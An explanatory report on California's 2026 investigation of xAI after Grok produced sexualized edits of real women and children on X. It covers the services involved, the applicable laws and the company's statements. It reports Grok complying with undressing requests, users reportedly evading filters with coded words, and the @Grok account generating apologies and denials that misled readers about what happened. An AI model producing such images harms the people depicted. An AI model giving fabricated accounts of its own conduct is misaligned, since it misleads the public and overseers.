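# xAI's response to California's Grok image investigation, and image generation by paying users

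## Grok, its owners and the images that led to the investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions, writes code and produces pictures and short videos. People can use it on its website, in its app or on the social network X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Most of those people were women, and some were children. The edited pictures appeared as public replies on X. Estimates put the number of sexualized images Grok produced in those weeks in the millions.

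Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026 and soon afterwards sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. xAI announced new safeguards. In February Bonta said that the company had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. This claim needs careful checking because "Grok" refers to several services, and a safeguard on one may not apply to the others.

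### Where Grok makes images

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest public description of these services. It reports the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Much of the description relies on the companies' written statements to the regulator, so it is a good guide to how the products fit together but less reliable on how well their safeguards worked.

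xAI operates the @Grok account on X, which it told the regulator is in many ways "like any other user account". A user tags the account in a thread, for instance under somebody's photo, and types a request. The account replies with the picture in the same thread, where anyone who can read the thread can see it. X Corp., the company that runs X, provides a separate chatbot in its own tab on X's website and app. xAI also runs standalone Grok, a website (grok.com) and mobile app separate from X, with a tab for Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. What users make in the chatbot or in standalone Grok stays out of public view unless they share a link.

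The "Edit image" button appears on pictures across X, including pictures that other people have posted. According to Creative Bloq, users clicked the button, typed the change they wanted into a text box, and could then download the result or share it on X. The button looked like part of X, but according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it sent users to standalone Grok at grok.com, which did the editing. A rule that applied only to the @Grok account would therefore not cover the button.

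The tools have kept changing, so the results of a January 2026 test may not apply to later versions. X later built Grok into its in-app photo editor, where users type the edit they want, according to Engadget. Grok Imagine Image 2.0, which xAI released under its later name, SpaceXAI, added a tool that changes only the region a user points at and accepts up to five source images at once, according to The Next Web.

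### What subscribers pay for

The relevant X subscriptions are X Premium and the more expensive Premium+. xAI sells Grok plans called SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. Social Media Today reported subscriber numbers from the IPO filing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which owned xAI by then. About 4.4 million people paid for X Premium or Premium+ and about 1.9 million for a SuperGrok plan. Grok had about 117 million monthly users, so at most 6 percent of them were subscribers of any kind.

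Some features of the more expensive plans were unrelated to images. Premium+ and SuperGrok subscribers got the Grok 3 language model first, in February 2025, and SuperGrok Heavy came with a more powerful version of Grok 4 that July. Image generation on X, by contrast, was at first free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

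In January 2026, xAI stopped the @Grok account from making images for anyone without an active X Premium subscription. The Canadian findings date the change to 8 January, while press reports put it on the 9th. According to Tech Brew (2026), users without a subscription got a reply that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a prompt to sign up. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the purpose was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. A subscription leaves a payment record but does not by itself change what the software will draw.

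The limit applied only to public replies. *Elon Musk's X Partially Restricts Grok's Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy*, a summary of tests by the technology site The Verge, listed the ways users could still edit images for free: the "Edit image" button on X's desktop site, a long press on a picture in the X app, the Grok tab, and standalone Grok.

| Route | Who runs it | Who sees the image | Free on 9 January 2026? |
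|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | xAI | Anyone who can read the thread | No, X Premium only |
| Grok tab inside X | X Corp. | The user, unless they share a link | Yes |
| "Edit image" button on X | xAI, through grok.com | The user, unless they post the result | Yes |
| Standalone Grok | xAI | The user, unless they share a link | Yes |

By 19 March xAI had also closed the Imagine tab in standalone Grok to people without a paid Grok plan. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had capped how much non-payers could generate in the chat tab as well. From then on, testing a free account could show little about what subscribers could make.

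### Who owns Grok

X.AI LLC ("xAI" in most legal papers) develops Grok and operates the @Grok account and standalone Grok. X Corp. runs X, the platform where the account's replies appear. Each has its own holding company, and on 28 March 2025 both holding companies became subsidiaries of a single parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. Musk announced this at the time as xAI buying X.

On 2 February 2026, less than three weeks after California opened its investigation, SpaceX bought the whole group. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It also put Grok and X in the same company as the Starlink satellite service, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings Corp., but the structure beneath did not change, so the xAI that Bonta had written to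 in January still existed.

SpaceX also took on the legal exposure. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that, as of December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could stem from complaints about sexualized images from Grok.

xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. On 4 October, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company named in the contract with Grok's users also changed. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect from 10 April, are an agreement with X.AI LLC, while SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, are an agreement with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Both documents describe the provider as a Nevada company.

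### What counts as an intimate or sexualized image

A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual image of a real person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, and making or sharing it is a crime. Both terms can cover deepfakes, which are images that software has altered or generated.

Many of the pictures are harder to classify. Users typically asked Grok to alter an ordinary photo of a clothed woman to show her in a bikini. Whether the result is an "intimate" image depends on which law applies and how much the picture shows. Researchers and reporters mostly counted "sexualized images", a wider category that includes pictures of people in bikinis and underwear, and each defined it differently. Their totals are therefore not counts of illegal images.

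### How the requests began and spread

The Grok chatbot inside X gained image generation in August 2024, more than a year before the scandal, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. It first used another company's model. In December 2024 xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, and extended image generation to standalone Grok. The @Grok account began making pictures from text in March 2025 and could also edit pictures about a month later. Anyone on X could then reply to a stranger's photo to ask for a change, and the result would appear beneath it.

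Requests to undress people surfaced within weeks, and by May 2025 users were getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, which had a "spicy mode" for adult content and was better than Aurora at preserving the face in the original photo. The May cases predate Grok Imagine, although *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) traced the problem to its launch. The new model probably made the fakes more convincing.

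X added the "Edit image" button on 23 and 24 December 2025. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reported that X's mobile app had offered the same function since at least April, in a menu that opened when a user pressed and held a picture. On the web version, the button appeared when the mouse passed over an image. People who posted photos had no setting to switch it off, and Roboin's only suggestion was that they use their profile to ask others not to edit their pictures. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that some users proposed posting photos as GIFs, which did not show the button but had lower image quality. Nightshade and Glaze, programs that artists use to spoil their work as training data for AI, did not protect against this kind of editing.

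*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that complaints poured in after the button appeared. The button cannot be the whole explanation, although the timing fits, because it led to grok.com, where a picture stayed private until the user posted it. The Canadian investigators found that the concerns arose mainly from the @Grok account, which had been editing photos since the spring. Most likely, the button showed many people what Grok could do, and they then asked for edits in public replies.

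The reason Grok complied so often is in dispute. xAI and X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had set out to get around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". According to Chan, Grok "apparently began granting a large number" of requests to alter other people's pictures, and on 6 January it was still responding to "put her in a transparent bikini". Coded prompts may well account for some of the worst images, but not the ordinary ones, since users could get those with plainly worded requests.

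### Timeline

- 23–24 December 2025: xAI rolls out the "Edit image" button on X.
- 28 December: xAI and X Corp., by their own account, learn of the problem and begin to investigate. The @Grok account posts an apology for a sexualized image of two girls whose ages it estimates at 12 to 16.
- 8 January 2026: The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok through the end of the year. xAI restricts image generation by the @Grok account to X Premium subscribers; press reports date this to 9 January.
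- 14 January: Bonta announces California's investigation. X announces an edit block, meant to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and a geoblock, which bars users from generating such images only in places where they are illegal. Bonta's cease and desist letter, a formal demand and not a court order, follows within days.
- 15 January: Canada's privacy commissioner opens complaints against X Corp. and xAI.
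- 2 February: SpaceX buys xAI.
- February: Bonta says that xAI has deflected responsibility and still lets paying subscribers generate some sexualized content.
- By 19 March: xAI closes the Imagine tab of standalone Grok to people without a paid Grok plan.
- 11 June: The Canadian commissioner finds the complaints well-founded and not yet resolved, because the companies have not demonstrated that their new safeguards are effective.
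- 12 June: SpaceX lists on the stock market and raises $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).
- July: xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- 4 October: Musk announces the change to SpaceXSI.
- 27 October: New terms of service name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as the provider of Grok, and the company enters November under that name.

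## What California demanded and under which laws

### The investigation and the letter

Bonta announced the investigation on 14 January 2026. He wanted to determine "whether and how xAI violated the law", according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly called on him the same day to investigate the company. Miller (2026) reported in *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* that no other US state had yet announced an investigation of Grok. Bonta also asked Californians to report pictures that showed them or their children undressed or in sexual acts. xAI's email to CalMatters (2026) did not address the outlet's questions about the investigation.

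Bonta sent the cease and desist letter on Friday 16 January. He listed its demands in a press release, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). xAI had to stop:

- creating, disclosing or publicizing "digitized sexually explicit material" of anyone who had not consented or was a minor at the time
- facilitating, or aiding and abetting, the same conduct by others
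- creating any image of a person who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in or simulating sexual conduct, or helping others to create or distribute one, including by altering a photo or using AI

The letter gave xAI until 5 pm on Tuesday 20 January to confirm what steps it was taking. This period, described in the press release as five days, included a weekend and a public holiday. Bonta also told the company to preserve evidence, which a prosecutor would need for any later lawsuit.

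By then xAI had announced the edit block and the geoblock. Bonta acknowledged these steps but wrote that their scope was unclear. He also called the earlier limit to paid subscribers an insufficient safeguard.

The press release states that xAI's practices violate California's civil laws, but in it Bonta also called the material "potentially illegal". His evidence in the release was news reports and one outside analysis of Grok's images. He did not mention any tests by his own office.

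### The civil law on sexual deepfakes

Civil Code section 1708.86 lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The legislature passed the original law in 2019 and strengthened it in 2025 with a bill, AB 621. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who had sued several deepfake websites, sponsored the bill. In a statement reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Chiu argued that the old law did not cover businesses that helped deepfake websites operate. He also thought the penalties prosecutors could win under their general powers were too small to deter much. AB 621 took effect on 1 January 2026, about a week after the "Edit image" button appeared on X.

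The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) defines digitized sexually explicit material as an image or video, created or substantially altered by realistic digital means, that shows a person nude or in sexual conduct. A person counts as nude only if the material shows their genitals, pubic area or anus, or a female's nipple or areola after puberty. Sexual conduct means acts such as intercourse, masturbation and sadomasochistic abuse. Consent requires a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the material, so posting a holiday photo on X is not consent to an edit of it.

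A person or company is liable if it both creates and intentionally discloses such material, or intentionally discloses material that somebody else created. Disclosing means publishing the material, making it available or distributing it to the public. The person or company must also have known, or had reason to know, that the person shown did not consent or was a minor. AB 621 added liability for anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" this conduct.

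Because of that last definition, xAI's legal exposure depends on where a user makes the picture and whether the user posts it. If the @Grok account replied in public with a nude edit, California could argue that xAI created and disclosed the picture. If a user makes the edit in standalone Grok and then posts it, the user has disclosed it, and California could pursue xAI for facilitating or abetting. If the user keeps it private, nobody has disclosed it to the public, so there is no violation for xAI to abet.

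Bonta's letter went further than the statute on this point because he demanded that xAI stop creating the material whether or not anyone disclosed it. The difference matters most for paying subscribers, who were the only people with access to the Imagine tab in standalone Grok from March 2026. If a subscriber made a nude edit there and never shared it, section 1708.86 would probably not apply.

Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who represents victims of deepfakes, described the same gap to CalMatters in an article that The Mendocino Voice (2026) republished. One client, a nanny, alleges that the father of the children she looks after made images of her from her Instagram photos. She found them on his iPad. Dordulian could not use the deepfake laws because the father had not distributed the images, so he had to rely on negligence and emotional distress claims instead.

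Both the person shown and a public prosecutor can sue. The person shown can recover whatever the defendant earned from the material, plus either their own losses or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work. If the defendant acted with malice, the maximum is $250,000. AB 621 raised these maximums from $30,000 and $150,000. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to stop.

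Under AB 621, a public prosecutor (the attorney general, a district attorney, a city attorney or a county counsel) can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violation was malicious, without proving that anyone suffered harm. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether each picture is a separate one. If so, the penalties for 21,200 pictures at $25,000 each would equal the $530 million that SpaceX set aside for possible litigation losses of all kinds.

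The Mendocino Voice's copy of the article says the $25,000 penalty applies to websites that refuse to comply within 30 days. Under the statute, the 30 days apply to businesses that supply a "deepfake pornography service" and keep doing so after a victim or prosecutor sends them evidence about it. A company that creates or discloses the images has no such grace period.

### How well the civil law fits xAI

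AB 621 is harshest on services whose "primary purpose" is to create deepfake pornography. The law treats their operators as having created and disclosed the images and presumes they knew there was no consent. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so California would struggle to put it in this category unless a court treated Grok Imagine's "spicy mode" as a separate service. Without the presumption, California has to prove what xAI knew or should have known.

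Much of that proof is already public. xAI and X Corp. say they learned of the problem on 28 December 2025, four days before AB 621 took effect. Users also posted many of their requests publicly, under photos of strangers. If a user requested a nude edit that way in January, xAI would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to doubt the pictured person's consent.

Pictures from December are a weaker basis for a case. New laws normally apply only to later conduct, and the older version of section 1708.86 had no clause on facilitating or abetting. It also covered only "audiovisual" works, a term that fits still images poorly. The legislature declared that one part of AB 621 restates existing law, but that part concerns deepfake pornography services.

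xAI could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. AB 621 exempts conduct that Section 230 protects. The company might argue that the user supplies both the photo and the instruction. California could reply that Grok made the new picture and that xAI's own account published it. That reply seems strong for the @Grok account. When a user downloads a picture from standalone Grok and posts it elsewhere, xAI can at least say that somebody else did the publishing.

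Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 621, thought the law was meant for exactly what happened on X. She had reminded the attorney general's office and other prosecutors that they could use it. Dordulian, a former sex-crimes prosecutor, also told CalMatters that X and xAI appeared to be violating the law. Both are persuasive about nude pictures on X, but neither addressed how narrowly the law defines nudity.

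### The criminal laws and the Unfair Competition Law

Penal Code section 647(j)(4) is California's "revenge porn" offense. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 926* (2024) extended it to computer-generated pictures. An adult commits the offense by intentionally creating and distributing a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person in certain sexual acts. A reasonable person must be likely to take the image for authentic. The distributor must know, or have reason to know, that it will cause serious emotional distress, and the victim must suffer that distress.

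These conditions make the offense harder to prove than a civil violation. A prosecutor needs a victim who can describe the distress, whereas AB 621 lets a prosecutor sue without proof of harm. xAI could also argue that readers would know the picture was fake, because the @Grok account's reply appears below the request for an edit. Section 1708.86 rules out that defense, because a disclaimer in the picture does not excuse it. The criminal penalties are also small for a large company. A first offense carries up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group. The maximum rises to a year and $2,000 if the victim is a minor.

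The offense could apply to users too. It covers anyone who "specifically requests" that another person distribute such an image, and a user who tags the @Grok account is asking for a public reply.

For sexual images of children, Bonta cited Penal Code section 311 and the sections after it. The California Legislature's *California SB 1381* (2024) added AI-generated and digitally altered material to several of them, with effect from January 2025:

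- **Section 311.1** covers producing or possessing obscene material with intent to distribute it, and distributing it, when it shows a minor in sexual conduct. It includes AI-generated images of what "appears to be" a minor. The penalty can be a term in state prison and a $10,000 fine.
- **Section 311.3** covers knowingly developing, duplicating, printing or exchanging an image of a person under 18 in sexual conduct. The prosecutor does not have to prove obscenity. A first offense carries up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine.
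- **Section 311.4** covers using a minor to pose or model for sexual images. With a commercial purpose, the sentence is three, six or eight years in prison.

Section 311.4 carries the longest prison sentences but fits Grok's case poorly, since a user who alters a school photo has not had the child pose for anything. It matters here mainly because it defines sexual conduct. Under the California Penal Code's *Section 311.4* (2024), the term includes simulated acts and the exhibition of the genitals, pubic area or rectal area "for the purpose of sexual stimulation of the viewer". Section 311.1 uses this definition, and section 311.3 has a similar one. All three offenses depend on what the defendant knew, which would be hard to prove against a company whose software produces images automatically.

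Bonta also cited Business and Professions Code section 17200, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Prosecutors can use a breach of another law, such as section 1708.86, as the "unlawful" practice. Chiu's 2024 lawsuit against deepfake websites did this with state and federal pornography laws. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, a tenth of the basic penalty under AB 621. But the law is broad enough that California could challenge unfair conduct or misleading claims about safeguards without showing that a particular picture was illegal.

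### Three pictures tested against the laws

Suppose a user tags the @Grok account under a stranger's photo, and the account publishes an edited version in its reply without the stranger's consent.

| Picture | Civil Code 1708.86 | Penal Code 647(j)(4) | Child sections of Penal Code 311 onward | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in an opaque bikini | No | Usually no | No | Only as an unfair or deceptive practice |
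| Nude adult | Yes | Possible, if it looks authentic and causes distress | No | Yes, through the civil violation |
| Real minor in sexual conduct | Yes | Possible, on the same conditions | Yes, with proof of knowledge | Yes, through the other violations |

An edit that puts someone in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating, does not produce "digitized sexually explicit material", the letter's term. The bikini covers every body part in the civil definition of "nude", and wearing one is not sexual conduct. But a "transparent bikini" edit meets the civil definition if a woman's nipples show through the fabric. The criminal definition is slightly wider. It includes any part of a woman's breast below the top of the areola that is uncovered or clearly visible through clothing, so a very small opaque bikini could meet it without meeting the civil one.

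If an ordinary bikini edit of an adult is legal in California, xAI's geoblock does not protect Californians from it. They would have to rely on the edit block, which xAI announced only for the @Grok account.

The nude edit meets the civil definition, and xAI's own account has published it. California could seek $25,000 without finding the woman or proving that she suffered harm. If a subscriber made the same picture in a private session in standalone Grok, it would probably not violate section 1708.86 until the subscriber shared it.

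California has the most options when the sexual image is of a minor. Consent is irrelevant under the civil law if the person shown was a minor. Section 311.3 requires neither obscenity nor publication, so it could apply to an image that a subscriber made privately, if the prosecutor proves that the defendant acted knowingly. If Grok invented the child, section 1708.86 would not apply, because the image has no real victim. A prosecutor could still use section 311.1, but would have to prove that the image was obscene.

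A picture of a child in a bikini does not show sexual conduct under these sections unless it exhibits the genitals, pubic area or rectal area for the viewer's sexual stimulation, or shows some other listed act. In his press release, Bonta complained of images of children in "minimal clothing", some of which may therefore fall outside the child sections he cited.

California's position is therefore strongest on sexual images of real children and on nude edits of adults that the @Grok account published. It is weakest on the most typical request, a bikini edit of an adult.

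### Bonta's AI oversight program

On 17 February Bonta said he was "beefing up" his office's in-house technical expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state legislature was considering a bill, which Reuters did not name, that would require his office to set up a program to build AI expertise. Bonta had already begun building the program, so he evidently did not need the bill to start, but a law would oblige later attorneys general to continue it.

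The report listed no budget, staff numbers or new legal powers for the program. Bonta had written that the scope of xAI's guardrails was unclear, and the program could probably help him check the company's assurances by testing Grok on each service and subscription. He did not say that it had done such tests.

In the same interview he warned against giving Congress sole authority to regulate AI, citing its record of gridlock on data protection. Some Republican lawmakers and parts of the industry wanted states to defer to federal authorities.

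### Where the case stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, almost eleven months after the letter, California had not announced that it had sued xAI, settled with it, subpoenaed it or closed the investigation.

Bonta's last known substantive comments on the case come from the February interview. His office was then still in discussions with xAI and seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, four weeks after that confirmation was due. Besides complaining about paying subscribers, he said that stopping now would not excuse what xAI had already done.

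The investigation was still open in April, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX had warned prospective investors that it could lose access to certain markets because of the investigations into xAI. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert also listed the case as "under investigation" that month in *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026), with the January letter as the latest event.

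*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported in November that there had been no update from California since January. This overlooks the February interview but is consistent with the lack of any formal step. Virginia and Oregon filed those lawsuits on 23 November, so California, the first state to announce an investigation, was not the first to sue.

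Bonta was much more public about another AI company in the same period. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 29 September and announced it the next day in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported on 17 November that he had then sued the company over what he called deceptive safety claims and dangerous AI models. This makes his office's silence on xAI evidence that little has happened, but only weak evidence, because prosecutors can also issue subpoenas and negotiate settlements in private.

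California still has time to sue. Section 1708.86 allows three years from when someone discovered the image, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. For images the @Grok account published in early January 2026, that period runs until at least January 2029.

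## What xAI said, and what it left unanswered

xAI said little in its own name about the sexualized images. Most public statements came from Musk, from the Safety account on X, or from text that the @Grok account generated when a user asked for it. These differ in how much they reveal about the company's position, and none of them was a reply to California.

### The first two weeks

Around New Year, Gizmodo asked xAI about users who were getting sexualized pictures of children from the @Grok account. xAI's automated reply was "Legacy Media Lies", according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*. Gizmodo got no other answer, and this stock reply to reporters did not give xAI's position on the case.

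Musk was joking about the trend at the time. He reposted a Grok picture of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini, and that Friday he posted a picture of a toaster in one. Gizmodo said he might have missed the pictures of children but suspected that he did not care. The posts show that he knew about the bikini edits, but not what he knew about images of minors.

X's Safety account posted the first official response on Saturday 3 January. It said that X removes illegal content, including CSAM, and warned that users who prompt Grok to make such material risk suspension and legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the account did not apologize for what Grok could do. Musk also promised "consequences" for people who used Grok to make illegal content, according to The Mendocino Voice.

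Both warnings concerned illegal content, so they did not cover the most typical request, a bikini edit of an adult, which is usually legal in California. It is also unclear whether X carried out the threat. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) reported that by 22 January X had not confirmed banning anyone since the outcry began. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the platform's "highest engagement days" without mentioning Grok.

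Musk gave his fullest defense on 14 January, the day Bonta announced the investigation. He wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok ..." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, and that it refuses to make anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. He also wrote that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug immediately.

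TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal* correctly noted that Musk had denied something narrower than the main complaint. His denial was about "naked" images of minors, which does not cover the many reported images of children in underwear or bikinis. He was also describing only what he knew, which is different from what Grok had produced. But the article went too far in objecting that nobody had accused Grok of making nude images of minors, because two days later the California Attorney General cited news reports of photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

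His point about obeying local law has a similar limit. It could be true while the bikini edits continued.

He also described criticism of Grok as censorship, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

### The apology that Grok generated

The nearest thing to an admission during the first week was a post from the @Grok account. It expressed deep regret for the sexualized image of two girls on 28 December, called it a failure in safeguards and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Bonta's cease and desist letter attributes this apology to xAI.

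A user had asked Grok for the apology. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduced the request: "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". After another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok's account dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone upset should log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. There is no obvious reason to treat the apology as xAI's position but not the defiant post.

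A language model produces text that fits the request, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's internal decisions, so its post is not good evidence that the company was reviewing anything. Its other posts were unreliable too. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, the account told one user that it did not "generate any images of children in bikinis", which contradicts the spirit of the apology, if not its exact words.

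On Friday 2 January, the account told a user who had reported more images of children that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". This reply was also generated text, although the "we" made it sound like a company announcement.

Many newsrooms reported these posts as statements by the company or by Grok. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected examples from Reuters, CNBC and Newsweek, whose headline read "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes". Reuters later changed its headline, according to Techdirt. The Daily Beast's headline went furthest, presenting the text as an admission by X.

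California's mistake is understandable because xAI had used the account for real announcements before. In July 2025, the @Grok account apologized for a series of extremist and antisemitic posts. Ha (2025) reported in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* that the apologies appeared to be an official statement from xAI, not AI-generated text. A reader in January 2026 could not easily tell whether this post was official or AI-generated without looking at the request above it.

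The January apology is still weak evidence. If California presented it in court as an admission, xAI could respond with the defiant version. The date xAI gave Canada's privacy commissioner, 28 December, would be better evidence of when xAI knew of the problem.

### What xAI told reporters and prosecutors

xAI did email CalMatters on 14 January, but it left the questions about Bonta's investigation unanswered. Two days later it did not respond when Reuters asked about the cease and desist letter, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. It did not respond to Reuters on 17 February either.

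By late January, xAI had met with a group of state attorneys general to discuss how it was preventing nonconsensual images, removing them, and reporting them to law enforcement, according to a law firm's summary, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (2026). The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) wrote that xAI had told attorneys general about "limited measures" that seemed to have reduced the volume of such images. The attorneys general wanted assurances that the measures were effective and would last.

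Bonta gave the 17 February interview in San Francisco jointly with Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong. He said his talks with the company were continuing and that he still wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He added that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did".

Bonta's complaint about subscribers appears in one sentence of the Reuters article, which reported him as saying that xAI "deflected responsibility and still permits some sexualized content generation for paying subscribers". The wording is the reporters', and the article does not quote Bonta directly on either point.

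Bonta's published remark does not specify whether the subscribers paid for X Premium or for a Grok plan such as SuperGrok, which service they used, or whether the content showed real people. A "spicy mode" image of an invented adult would not violate the deepfake law he had cited. He may have meant nonconsensual images of real people, the subject of his investigation, but the wording does not establish that. He also did not explain in the article how his office knew what subscribers could make.

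The rest of the interview was about AI companies more generally. Bonta described his new oversight program and said it was unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. He said that after his office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, state authorities told the company that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. Tong called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" and expected it to become a bigger battle than opioids.

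By early December 2026, neither xAI nor Bonta's office had published a reply to the January letter. xAI may well have answered in private, since Bonta said talks were continuing. Without the correspondence, outsiders cannot check whether "deflected responsibility" fairly describes what the company told him.

xAI was willing to fight Bonta in public on another subject. It was already suing him over a California law that requires AI companies to disclose the data they use to train their models. A federal judge declined to block that law, as Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* reported in March. On Grok's images the company made no comparable public argument to California.

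### Who is responsible for an image

In public, xAI and Musk consistently put the responsibility on users. xAI had already written this into its June 2025 terms, before the scandal. Under those terms, which SpaceXSI has since replaced, a user's prompts and uploads were "Input", what Grok produced was "Output", and both together were "User Content". The user was responsible for all of it, including for making sure it was legal.

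A contract like this binds only xAI and its customer. It may let xAI suspend users or perhaps recover costs from them, but neither the woman in the photo nor the state of California agreed to hold the user responsible instead of xAI. The same terms also asked users to credit the service "as having generated the Output", which is awkward for xAI because it wants to treat the picture as the user's own work.

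SpaceXSI made the case at greater length on 23 November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued it. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quoted the statement, which a spokesperson emailed to Newsweek and the company posted on X. The company called sexual content involving minors abhorrent. It said that people who tried to make such material or explicit images of real people had deliberately broken the terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections when some of these "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine. According to the statement, the company now screens every prompt before generating an image, checks every image afterwards, takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement. It wanted those responsible prosecuted "to the fullest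 extent of the law".

There is some truth in this. Users picked the targets and typed the requests, and many of them evidently meant to humiliate someone. They may also have broken the law. Techdirt, which was scathing about Musk, thought people were underestimating the legal risk to users who made such requests in public. Some users may have disguised their requests, as the companies told the Canadian regulator.

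But many users did not need to get around any safeguards. In early January, The Daily Beast found a user who had openly asked Grok, under a stranger's selfie, to add "erotically placed" tentacles wrapped around her, and Grok complied. Gizmodo described an equally open request to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", but that example is less reliable because Gizmodo took the details from a timeline that Grok had generated.

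Musk correctly wrote that Grok does not make images spontaneously. But when a user asks for an edit, Grok makes the picture on xAI's computers, and if the user tags the @Grok account, xAI's own account also publishes the result. California's law can apply to both the user and the company, so holding the user responsible does not clear xAI.

The company's argument is stronger for standalone Grok, where users do any publishing themselves. If SpaceXSI now screens every prompt and every image, a user who still gets an explicit picture of a real person has probably made a deliberate effort to do so. "Bad actors" would then describe such users more accurately in late 2026 than in the previous January.

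The November statement also left several things out:

- **Bikini and underwear edits.** The company described protections against "explicit" images. Most of the pictures that caused the scandal were milder than that.
- **The @Grok account.** The statement blamed misuse of Grok Imagine, although the account's public replies had been the main source of concern.
- **Paying subscribers.** SpaceXSI did not mention Bonta's complaint or explain whether subscribers could make anything that other users could not.
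- **Dates and numbers.** It did not reveal when it introduced the screening or how many accounts it had acted against.

The missing date matters because Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on prompts and outputs and was not adequately tested before release. Both sides could be right if the company added its filters after January. Whether the company acted "promptly" is easier to check. Counting from 28 December, xAI took 11 days to limit the @Grok account's image generation to X Premium subscribers, and X took 17 days to announce the edit block.

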